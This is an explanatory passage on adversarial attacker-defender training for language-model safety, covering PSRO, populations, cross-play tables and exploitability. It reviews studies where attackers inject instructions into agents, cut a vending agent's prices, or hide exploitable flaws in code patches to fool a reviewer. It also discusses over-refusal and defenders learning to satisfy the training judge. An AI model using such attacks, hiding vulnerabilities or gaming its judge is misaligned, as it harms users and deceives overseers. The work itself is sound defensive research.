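A defender that trains only against the current attacker can forget how to block older attacks, so training can cycle. Keeping old opponents in training, or training against several at once, lowers the defender's reward when it forgets. This helps prevent forgetting and cycling, but it helps less when no attacker has found the attack that matters.

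Suppose a developer saves three attackers from successive points in a run, and the three defenders trained against them. Each attacker mostly uses its own family of attacks. The table gives invented attack success rates in per cent.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Attacker 2 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Attacker 3 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Each defender blocks its own attacker best and has lost what the previous defender learned. Attacker 3 succeeds 50% of the time against Defender 3, but it could raise that to 70% by returning to either older family of attacks. If it does, the next defender relearns an old defence and the cycle starts again.

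### Archives, populations and Pareto selection

Training with an archive mixes earlier opponents in with the current one. If Defender 3 faces all three attackers equally often, it fails 63% of the time, compared with 50% for Defender 1. Its reward now reflects the defences it has lost. Active Attacks similarly trains its final defender on attacks from every round. Saved attacks take less compute to use than saved attackers, but a saved attacker can write new prompts.

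The main drawback of an archive of old attackers is the training time it takes. If training draws equally often from 20 old attackers and the current one, the current one supplies less than 5% of the prompts. A developer therefore has to limit the archive or give recent attackers more weight.

Population training uses several attackers and several defenders at once. If four attackers each had an independent 20% chance of finding a neglected family of attacks, at least one would find it 59% of the time. But attackers copied from the same model and trained on the same reward aren't independent, so the real benefit may be much smaller. A population of four also needs four times as much training data, or each member gets a quarter as much.

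Pareto selection treats each opponent as a separate objective. One defender replaces another only if it does at least as well against every attacker and better against at least one. None of the three defenders in the table can replace another, so all three survive, which preserves rare skills that averaging the scores would hide.

However, selection weakens as opponents accumulate. If a new defender had an independent, even chance of outperforming an old one against each of ten attackers, it would do better against all ten in only about one in 1,000 comparisons. Adding opponents also requires more matches, because every defender has to play every attacker.

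### Choosing the mixture from a payoff table

In fictitious play, each side repeatedly picks its best reply to the average of the other side's past play. Suppose each model in the table has played once. Attacker 3 does best against an equal mix of defenders, succeeding 63% of the time, and Defender 1 does best against an equal mix of attackers. These two play next, which increases their weight in the averages. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages approach an equilibrium, but this can be slow because weak early strategies lose weight only gradually.

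Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate the weights from the payoff table. One round has four steps:

1. Test every attacker against every defender and fill in the table.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium mixture. Here both sides give their three models weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those weights, and a new defender against attackers drawn the same way.
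4. Test the new models against all the others, which adds seven cells to the table, and solve it again.

To check the weights in step 2, take the attackers' mixture against Defender 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(10)+\tfrac{1}{3}(70)+\tfrac{1}{2}(70)=60$$

The result is also 60% against Defenders 2 and 3, so the defenders can't gain by changing their weights. The same sum along each row shows that the attackers can't either.

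Now suppose each old attacker succeeds 30% of the time against the new defender, while the new attacker succeeds 65% of the time against each old defender and 45% against the new one. The equilibrium of the larger table puts all the weight on the two new models, and the attack success rate falls from 60% to 45%.

The method guards against forgetting by keeping old models in the table. Suppose the next defender cuts Attacker 4's success to 20% but again lets Attacker 1 succeed 70% of the time, while Attackers 2 and 3 stay at 30%. If we ignore any new attacker, Attacker 1 would return with about 38% of the attackers' weight, and the defender after that would have to train against it.

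Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium as the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best reply. In step 3, the new attacker gained 5 points against the old defenders' mixture and the new defender gained 30 against the old attackers' mixture, so exploitability was at least 35 points. But training has to find these replies, and a poor search underestimates exploitability. If every attacker in the table uses family 1, as in the earlier standoff, solving the table does not reveal the defender's weakness to family 2.

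PSRO also takes a lot of compute. Starting from one model on each side, 15 rounds require training 30 new models and produce 256 pairings. At 300 prompts per pairing, filling in the table takes about 77,000 exchanges.

The solution is often a mixture of defenders, but developers usually release one model. In the original table, each single defender fails 70% of the time against some attacker, and only the mixture lowers the worst case to 60%. A company could serve a random mixture, but someone who kept retrying an attack would eventually reach a defender vulnerable to it.

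### Keeping one stable reference opponent

Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, propose a cheaper kind of memory. Each population keeps a reference strategy, called a marker gene, for the other side to play against. Every candidate plays the opposing marker and a random sample of current opponents. Its score is

$$F=\alpha B+(1-\alpha)G$$

where $B$ is its result against the marker and $G$ is its average against the sample. The weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.9. It falls towards 0.5 when a candidate does well against the marker but badly against current opponents, so specialising against the marker pays less.

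The marker changes only after the top quarter of the population has beaten a target score for several generations in a row, and its replacement must also have survived several generations. In the main test, both periods were five generations.

That test used rock-paper-scissors with two populations of 100. The populations kept cycling both without any memory and with a hall of fame, an archive of past champions. A Pareto rule led to stagnation because the populations lost diversity. With the marker, the populations settled close to the equilibrium. Keeping old opponents therefore does not always stop cycling, even in a very simple game.

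The marker method wasn't consistently better than PSRO, though. In a version with 100 moves, the marker method ended closer to the equilibrium, with a divergence of 0.004 compared with 0.012 for PSRO. With 1,000 moves, PSRO was closer, at 0.001 compared with 0.011.

The marker adds only one contest per candidate in each generation, but someone has to set the target score. Shi and colleagues, who worked with small games rather than language models, added a controller that adjusts that score during training. A language model defender might soon block every attack from a fixed reference attacker, which would make the rule for replacing the marker even more important.

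### An early population of language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* applied PSRO to red teaming in 2023. The Peking University researchers used models with three billion parameters, and each conversation lasted three rounds. The opening prompt came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the next two. A separate model scored the toxicity of each reply, giving harmful replies positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The attacker's reward was the toxicity score plus a bonus for differing from the rest of its population, and the defender's reward was the negative of that total.

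Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale. The success rate of the human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, and that of attacks in the later rounds ended at around 10%. The attackers also became stronger, and their success rate against the untrained defender rose from 40% to about 70%.

For comparison, other models were trained against a single fixed opponent, and they learned to beat that opponent but failed against one from the population. Higher scores favor the attacker. The defender averaged −9.65 against its training opponent and +7.43 against an attacker from the population. The attacker averaged +10.02 against its training opponent and −6.90 against a defender from the population.

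This is good evidence against training with a fixed opponent but weaker evidence for populations, because the researchers didn't train a single attacker and defender that adapted to each other for comparison. The toxicity model also supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

They also found that the variation in payoffs rose and then fell during training, and argue from this that the game contains many cycles at intermediate skill levels. If so, a population of opponents would matter most in the middle of a run. But payoffs can also vary because some models are simply stronger than others.

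Most later safety systems, including Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGRPO, went back to one attacker and one defender. TriPlay-RL rewarded its attacker for beating two outside models as well as its own defender. GPT-Red and *Peer Pressure* brought back larger sets of opponents in 2026.

### GPT-Red and its varied defenders

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5 against a set of its earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented, but they don't say how much money or how many computing hours it took.

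Each exercise begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The system selects a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data. After trying out drafts, the attacker submits one attack. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, unless the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing material that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the inserted instructions and completing its original task, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

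In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that using many defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each model's particular weaknesses. They trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders and retested the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which the researchers take as a sign of varied strategies.

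However, all nine defenders were frozen, and the paper gives no matching measure of diversity for an attacker trained against only one. Attacks that share a strategy can also fail to transfer if they depend on details that differ between models. The experiment makes it plausible that using several defenders helps, but it doesn't show how much.

The evidence of lasting progress comes from smaller controlled runs. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, which is hard to explain by cycling. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily, and it ended higher than when the defender trained against frozen attackers, even those that could test their drafts. These runs seem to have used only one defender at a time, so they suggest that self-play can make progress without a varied set of defenders.

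Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against held-out ones, and were more likely to narrow their attacks. These findings agree with Tava's results and the 2023 population study, but Wallace's paper gives no figures for them.

The finished attacker, GPT-Red, was strong. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, it found more working attacks than human contestants or GPT-5.5. It also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. On ten data-theft exercises, with three runs per model, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

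OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. The new model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests that held out strong attacks, datasets or a whole subject area. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it in the competition scenarios succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks, once the researchers had corrected a grading error. In one difficult category of direct attack, it resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

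These gains can't be credited to the varied defenders, or even entirely to GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red also generated many of the test attacks. The researchers mention tests for over-refusal, but the main text gives no results from them.

It is also unclear how much the attacker and defenders coevolved in the final run. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders as training at the same time as the attacker, but for this run they list only past models and don't say whether those models kept training. If they didn't, the attacker trained against a fixed pool, and the two sides adapted to each other mainly from one released model to the next.

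### Populations that compete over working code

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, compare populations with a single attacker-defender pair more directly. Their attacker completes a programming task in a real application while hiding a known type of security weakness in its patch. The defender reviews the patch. The attacker earns a reward only if the patch builds, passes its tests, completes the task and allows a working exploit in an isolated container. It earns more when the defenders are less confident that the patch is vulnerable. On some tasks it must instead write a clean patch that looks suspicious.

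Each side has four adapters on one frozen base model. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest adapter on each side with a modified copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. It judges each adapter by its results and by how much its strategies differ from the others'.

The population also changes how the attackers earn credit. Two attackers receive the same task and face the same four frozen defenders, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the other's. If they earn 0.32 and 0.68, their advantages are −0.36 and +0.36. The subtraction cancels out the difficulty of the task and the strength of the defenders. Defenders that review the same patch are compared in the same way.

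The researchers tested the defenders on four applications not used in training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable patches caught and the share of clean patches accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3 |
| Attacker frozen | 60.8 |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4 |
| Four separate pairs, with the defenders voting | 62.2 |
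| Population, rewards compared across the whole batch | 62.5 |
| Full method without replacement or the diversity score | 63.6 |
| Full method | 64.8 |

The full method beat the single pair by 3.4 points. That lead fell to 1.1 points when the population used an ordinary batch-wide comparison, so most of the gain came from comparing members on identical tasks. Freezing the attacker lowered performance by 4.0 points, so letting it adapt mattered about as much as having a population.

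Replacing weak members and rewarding diversity added 1.2 points and kept strategies more varied. Without these two steps, the adapters used an average of 3.2 of six kinds of variation, compared with 5.4 with them, and five of twelve runs collapsed, compared with one. With so few runs, a difference in collapses that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

Pahwa and colleagues also found that both models improved while the attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed around 14% throughout training. The attacker's success rate against the original defender rose from 19% to 37%, and the defender's accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. The final defender had forgotten little, since it caught 94.2% of the patches that earlier versions had missed.

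A run took about eight hours on a machine with four GPUs, and most of that time went to building and testing patches. The population used 2,000 attacker-written patches in total, the same number as the single pair, so each of its four attackers wrote only about 500. The developers keep one defender at the end, so the finished system takes no more compute to use.

### Does a verifiable outcome prevent stalling?

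Judging attacks by running the code removes one cause of a poor standoff, because neither side can gain from a judge mistaking a harmless patch for a dangerous one. Pahwa and colleagues compared their exploit tests with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. Static analysis flagged 35 of the 191 patches with no working exploit as vulnerable and missed 19 of the 409 that had one. Using it as the judge would therefore have rewarded some attacks that didn't work and failed to reward others that did.

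The exploit tests still miss some weaknesses. Each test detects a single type, chosen before training, so an attacker gets no reward for introducing any other type. When the researchers checked 60 supposedly clean patches by hand, two arguably weakened security in ways the tests didn't cover. Both sides could become very good at the tested types while the defender remained poor at the rest.

Strict tests can also make disengagement more likely. If both attackers in a comparison fail to produce a working patch, neither learns. After supervised training, about 70% of patches passed, so both attackers failed in at least 9% of comparisons. Without supervised training, only 6% passed, so the attackers learned nothing from at least 88% of comparisons. The resulting defender scored 54.2%, below the 59.3% it would have scored with supervised training alone.

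A version for jailbreaks suggests that populations can help without a verifiable outcome. In training, a classifier judged whether an attack had produced a harmful reply, and the defender was a guard model that screened prompts for a separate chat model. Attacks from WildGuardTest succeeded 36.0% of the time with no guard, 8.2% with a guard trained in a single attacker-defender pair, and 4.6% with a guard trained by the full method. Refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts were almost the same for the two guards, at 3.7% and 3.8%. The judge in these tests was a different model from the training classifier, and results from a second independent judge also favoured the population.

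In this version, the population with batch-wide comparison reduced attack success to 5.9%, so the population accounted for most of the improvement over the single pair. The single pair also used fewer attack families, 3.1 out of six compared with 5.4. But it still reduced attack success slightly below the 9.2% for a guard that had only supervised training, so it hadn't stalled completely.

### Keeping an equilibrium after finding it

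A population can reach a good solution and then lose it through further changes. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies when this happens. In a strict Nash equilibrium, either side does worse if it alone switches strategy. The algorithm studied builds each new generation by repeatedly selecting one strategy from each population and mutating both.

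Suppose a share $\gamma$ of all possible pairings between the two populations are at the equilibrium. The algorithm is stable if this share almost certainly stays above $\gamma$ for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Let $q$ be the chance that mutation leaves both selected strategies unchanged, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the lowest chances that selection picks an equilibrium strategy for each side. The algorithm is stable if

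$$q > \frac{\gamma}{\alpha\beta}$$

for every way of dividing the share $\gamma$ between the two populations. If the share is 30% and selection alone would raise it to at least 40%, mutation must leave more than 75% of pairs unchanged. For long strings of bits that mutate independently, that allows an average of only about 0.14 changes per string. Benford and Lehre also prove that stronger mutation makes some algorithms unstable, and that under further conditions the equilibrium strategies nearly disappear within a short time.

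A low mutation rate improves stability but slows exploration, because it produces fewer new strategies. It can also help keep a population in a mediocre stable state.

The theorem doesn't cover language models, whose weights change through gradient steps rather than random mutation. It also doesn't cover equilibria that depend on mixing strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or those where a player loses nothing by switching, like always refusing in the earlier toy game. Saving copies during training is a simpler way to avoid losing a good defender. It takes few resources, but the developer then has to work out which copy is best.

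## How can stalled progress be told from real progress?

Training scores don't show whether a run is still making progress, because each saved copy of the defender was scored against a different attacker. For the same reason, a developer can't use these scores to pick the best copy. The main remedies are to test models from different points in training against each other and to test the defender against attackers from outside the run.

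### The Red Queen effect

When both sides improve at the same pace, neither wins more often, so the scores stay flat even though both are getting better. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller made this point in 1995, when they were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. They were applying an idea from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 he used the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay where she is, as an image for species that keep adapting to one another without pulling ahead.

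Scores can also rise and fall when neither side is improving, as in cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call a graph of such scores over time effectively meaningless.

To tell stalled progress from real progress, Cliff and Miller tested the best individual from each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. This is a form of cross-play, which means testing an attacker from one point in training against a defender from another.

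### Reading a cross-play table

Suppose a developer saves three attackers and three defenders at successive points in a run and tests every pairing. The three tables below give invented attack success rates in per cent. In the first, both sides make progress:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Attacker 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Attacker 3 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

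In the next, both sides have stalled:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attacker 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attacker 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the last, they are cycling:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Attacker 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs models from the same point in training. Every entry on it is 30% in all three tables, so the training scores at these checkpoints would be identical. The differences appear only when comparing defenders against the same attacker, along a row, or attackers against the same defender, down a column.

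In the progress table, Attacker 1's success rate falls from 30% to 5% as the defender improves, and the success rate against Defender 1 rises from 30% to 70% as the attacker improves. In the stalled table, replacing any model with an earlier one leaves the success rate unchanged. In the cycling table, Attacker 1 succeeds 10% of the time against Defender 2 but 60% of the time against Defender 3, which has lost the earlier defence. Attacker 3 has also regressed, and succeeds only 10% of the time against Defender 1.

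Comparing neighbouring checkpoints isn't enough to detect a cycle. In the cycling table, each new attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the previous defender, and each new defender holds the previous attacker to 10%. In the progress table the figures are 50% and 15%, so the cycling run looks better on this comparison. The cycle shows up in the top right and bottom left corners, which pair the oldest models with the newest.

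Training the attacker and defender in turns makes the curves even more misleading. If the attacker goes first, the training score swings between 30% and 60% in the cycling run and between 30% and 50% in the progress run. Both runs look like active competition, but neither side makes lasting gains in the cycling run.

The number of prompts also matters. A measured rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points with 100 prompts per pairing and about 5 points with 300. A defender that improves by two points per checkpoint would therefore look stalled in a table of three checkpoints.

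Real tables are rarely this tidy. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots of this kind in published work on coevolution. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None showed the regular diagonal stripes that Cliff and Miller had predicted for cycling.

To find out what a tartan pattern in the plot means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors. When each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had clear stripes. When the players were small programs that reacted to the opponent's last move, the populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern. The plot also showed a tartan pattern when they removed selection, so that the players changed only at random.

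In rock-paper-scissors, irregular cycling could be distinguished from random drift only by looking at the moves themselves. Under selection, whenever one side's best player favoured rock, the other side's went on to favour paper, whereas under random drift the two sides changed independently. For language models, the equivalent is a record of which families of attack each attacker uses and which ones each defender blocks.

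### Adding an attacker from outside the run

When the table stalls, the defender may be about as good as it can be without refusing harmless requests, or the pair may be in a mediocre stable state. The table alone isn't enough to tell which, because all three attackers may be using the same family of attacks.

Suppose the developer now tests Defender 3 against a held-out attacker, which succeeds 70% of the time. The run's own attacker is then clearly far weaker than it could be. The defender probably is too, and the developer can check by training a copy of it on some of the new attacks. If the remaining attacks then succeed only, say, 20% of the time, without more over-refusal, a better defender was possible and the run had settled in a mediocre stable state. If not, the model may be too small to tell those attacks from harmless requests.

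If several strong attackers of different kinds all fail to exceed a 30% success rate, there is probably little left to gain in this setup. Their strength needs separate evidence, such as high success rates against other defenders, because weak attackers would fail too.

### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that much confusion about coevolution comes from using the word "progress" for three different things. Local progress means that a newer model does better than an older one against the current opponents. Historical progress means that it does better against all the opponents the run has produced so far, and global progress means that it does better against all possible opponents. All three compare the two models against the same opponents, and neither model has to beat those opponents.

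In the cycling table, Defender 3 shows local progress over Defender 2 because it fails 30% of the time against Attacker 3, compared with 60% for Defender 2. It shows no historical progress because both defenders fail 33% of the time when averaged over all three attackers. In the progress table, that average falls from 32% for Defender 2 to 17% for Defender 3.

Training rewards only local progress, though an archive of old opponents can add historical progress. Developers want global progress, but nobody can calculate it because that would require testing against attackers that nobody has found yet. Miconi also warns that historical and global progress can conflict. A method may discard a model that does slightly worse against past opponents but would have done better against unfamiliar ones.

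Testing a model against opponents from independent training runs gives a partial estimate of its real progress. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. In one run, several champions had perfect records against the opponents from that run, so those results could not distinguish between them. Against opponents from other runs, two of these champions still won nearly every contest, while others won far fewer.

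The same run shows why a developer should keep old copies. One early champion could have beaten every opponent that the other side ever produced. Evolution replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent, and the replacement then lost to a new strategy.

For a language model, the equivalent test is to repeat the training with a different random seed and use the second run's attackers against the first run's defenders. Passing this test is still only partial evidence of global progress, because the two runs' attackers may overlook the same attacks if they start from the same model and learn from the same judge.

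### Predator and prey robots

The best-known test of whether coevolution produces lasting progress is Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 paper *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, which evolved neural networks to control two kinds of simulated robot in an arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but could sense only within about 4 cm. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 control steps (about 50 seconds), and otherwise the prey won.

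Each side had 100 robots, which evolved for 100 generations against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The researchers then tested the best robot from each generation against the best opponent from every generation, which gives a 100-by-100 cross-play table. Averaged over ten runs of the experiment, performance did not improve.

The robots' behaviour explains why. Predators switched between chasing the prey and lying in wait, and prey switched between running and staying still near a wall. Chasing works against prey that stay still, running works against chasers, lying in wait works against runners, and staying still works against predators that wait. In the best run, the prey took up running in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and took it up again in generations 58 and 98.

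When each robot instead faced opponents drawn from all earlier generations, results in the table rose steadily and ended near the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy but kept them long enough to refine them. But in direct contests with robots from the original method, their advantage was smaller than expected from the two tables.

Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a wide-angle camera. With this change, ordinary coevolution made progress without an archive, probably because the prey could improve a strategy instead of having to switch to another. Adding the archive further improved the results in the cross-play table. But when robots from the two methods competed, those trained without the archive tended to win, although results varied a lot between runs. The better table results came with somewhat worse robots, which is the conflict between historical and global progress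 that Miconi describes.

Two decades later, Simione and Nolfi (2019) still reported that experiments on competitive coevolution had shown no long-term global progress, and that endless cycling was the most common result. A larger experiment has since produced different results. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four algorithms on a similar task, with ten runs of each and 75 billion simulation steps per run. The predator's score was the share of the time limit remaining when it caught the prey, and the prey's score was one minus that.

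Three of the algorithms rely on archives. Archive draws opponents at random from all past champions. Maxsolve* keeps at most 25,000 champions and removes those that others outperform. Archive* makes its shared archive more varied by filling it from ten populations on each side.

The fourth, Generalist, has no archive. It keeps 80 robots on each side, and every 20 generations it copies ten of them and trains the copies against ten strong opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy enters the population only if it outperforms one of the weakest members. This filters out changes that help against the training opponents but hurt against the rest.

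To compare the methods, the researchers took a champion from each side of every run and had all 40 predators face all 40 prey. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Generalist's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant for both predators and prey. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase. With Archive and Maxsolve*, robots from the end of a run did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only against opponents from the last four of ten phases. Some opponents from earlier phases were harder to beat than newer ones, which a developer who tested only against recent checkpoints would have missed.

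Even the best method left weaknesses. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a Generalist predator that was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth. An average over many opponents can hide a weakness like this, even though a single weakness is enough for an attacker to succeed.

### Exploitability

Exploitability looks for the worst weakness instead of the average. With PSRO, it was the sum of what both sides could gain by switching strategy. To judge a single defender $D$, only the attacker's part matters:

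$$E(D)=\max_{A} S(A,D)-S(A_{\text{now}},D)$$

Here $S(A,D)$ is the success rate of attacker $A$ against defender $D$, and $A_{\text{now}}$ is the current attacker. If the current attacker succeeds 30% of the time and the best possible attacker would succeed 70% of the time, exploitability is 40 percentage points.

Nobody knows the best possible attacker, so researchers approximate it by freezing the defender and training a fresh attacker against it. They use that attacker's success rate in place of the highest possible rate. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that freezing one player turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the opponent no longer changes.

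Training an opponent specifically against a frozen agent can reveal weaknesses that seemed unlikely from the agent's normal results. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which an equal share of the score is 14.3%. An opponent trained this way against one agent scored at least 54%.

The result is only a lower bound, because the fresh attacker may do much worse than the best possible one. If it reaches 45% in the example above, the estimate is 15 points when the true figure is 40. A high estimate therefore proves a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the fresh attacker failed to find it.

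Nolfi and Floreano saw such a search fail. In a more complex arena, they froze the best prey from each of ten runs and evolved new predators against it from scratch. In eight runs, the best new predator caught the prey less than 15% of the time, though predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught it at least 25% of the time in nine of the ten. The new predators faced an expert from the start and almost never won, so their success rates differed too little for selection to favor the better ones. A new attacker can become disengaged from a strong defender in the same way.

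An attacker can also get worse with more training. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) trained adversaries in a laser tag game for 50 million steps, twice as long as their victims. On average, the adversaries got worse after the first 20 million. A developer should therefore save several versions of the fresh attacker during training and use the best.

Several attackers give a tighter bound than one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents from different starting points, each with a different method, and keeps the strongest. Picking the highest of several noisy results biases the estimate upward. If three attackers each have a true success rate of 30% and the developer tests each on 100 prompts, the highest measured rate will average about 34%. Testing the selected attacker again on new prompts removes this bias.

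A fresh attacker's starting point also matters. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compares training against a frozen agent as a black box with training that starts from the agent's own models. For a language model, copying the current attacker would save training time, but the copy would start with the same narrow range of attacks. If the current attacker is stuck on family 1, at least one fresh attacker should not start as a copy of it.

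A defender can have low exploitability and still be bad. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that weak players can be hard to exploit, for example if they all follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. Similarly, a defender that always refuses has zero exploitability.

The subtraction can also mislead. If the current attacker succeeds 70% of the time and no attacker does better, exploitability is again zero, even though the defender is weak. Developers should therefore report the best attacker's success rate alongside the difference.

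### Checking a run while it trains

Each kind of failure leaves a different trace, so a developer needs several checks. The table lists seven, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with mixed outcomes | Disengagement | A standoff in which some attacks still work |
| Number of strategies among successful attacks | An attacker that repeats itself | Whether the unused strategies would work |
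| Compliance with harmless requests | Over-refusal | Weakness to attacks |
| Second judge | Gains that come from exploiting the training judge | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Held-out attacks | Weakness to attacks outside the run | Weakness to attacks that aren't in the test set |
| Cross-play with saved checkpoints | Cycling and forgetting | Weakness to attacks that no saved attacker uses |
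| Fresh attacker | A standoff that the current attacker can't leave | Weaknesses that the fresh attacker doesn't find |

The share of mixed groups takes almost no extra work to calculate, because training already produces the scores. Counting complete failures and complete successes separately helps, since they need opposite remedies. A high share of mixed groups doesn't rule out a mediocre stable state. The attacker stuck on family 1, for example, would still get mixed outcomes in most of its groups.

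To compare strategy counts across checkpoints, the developer should classify the same number of attacks by strategy at each one, all written from the same seed prompts. A larger sample would turn up more strategies even if the attacker hadn't changed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* takes a similar approach, mapping attacks on 1,000 seed prompts during training.

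The count of attack families should include only attacks that work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that are ineffective. Counting the ineffective ones would make an attacker look more varied than it is. Recording which families appear at each checkpoint, as well as how many, helps to tell cycling from drift.

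The harmless requests used for testing should include both plainly worded ones and ones that resemble attacks, because Wen's group found that a defender can answer the first kind and refuse many of the second. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because useless answers raise the compliance rate as much as good ones do.

A second judge should rescore replies from early and late in the run, including replies that the training judge marked safe. Rescoring matters most when one judge supplies both models' rewards, as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, because neither model is rewarded for exposing the judge's mistakes.

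Suppose attack success falls from 30% to 10% when measured by the training judge. If it falls from 35% to 15% when measured by a second judge not used in training, the second judge is probably just stricter and the improvement is real. If it falls only from 35% to 34%, the defender has mostly learned to satisfy the training judge. The training curves can't distinguish these cases, and in AdvGame the judge that was easier to exploit even produced better-looking curves.

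Held-out attacks are a less reliable test when a developer also uses them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all truly fail on 10% of attacks, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 300. On average, the best result will show a failure rate of about 7%. The developer can avoid this error by using one set of attacks to choose the checkpoint and another for the final test. The attacks should also come from several methods, including some that adapt to the defender.

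A cross-play table, like PSRO's payoff table, takes more compute to fill as saved models accumulate. Using only every fourth checkpoint on each side cuts the number of pairings by a factor of 16. Miconi and Channon tested about every tenth generation of their creatures, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100 but still showed the long-term trends. However, this sampling may miss very short cycles.

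In single-exchange training, the attacker writes its prompt before the defender replies, so the developer can save each attacker's prompts and reuse them against every defender. This also makes the comparison fairer, because all the defenders face the same prompts. Attackers that revise their drafts after seeing the defender's replies, as GPT-Red does, have to attack each defender separately. Wallace and colleagues found steady gains across GPT-Red's checkpoints, which are stronger evidence of real progress than a training curve.

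Training a fresh attacker is the most direct test for a mediocre stable state, but it can take as much training as the original run. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained AdvGRPO's attacker before its contest with the defender. Training three fresh attackers for that long each would take more steps than the contest did. A developer might therefore train fresh attackers only at the start, in the middle and when the reward curves go flat. Each could first train against an early defender, before facing the one under test, to reduce the risk of disengagement.

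A single success by a fresh attacker doesn't prove that a run has stalled. Newly evolved opponents easily beat the final champions in three of Nolfi and Floreano's four settings, including two where the cross-play tables had shown progress. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that in some tasks every strategy, however general, has some simple counter. If that is true of language models, a fresh attacker will always find an attack that works.

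The trend across checkpoints is more informative than any single result, provided that every fresh attacker gets the same amount of training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. New opponents won less when trained against later versions of Solly, ending at about 0.25 units per round. If fresh attackers succeed against three successive defenders 70%, 55% and 40% of the time, the defender is still improving, even if its training score has stayed at 30%. If they succeed 70% of the time against all three, it has probably stalled.

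## Do published training runs end in weak standoffs?

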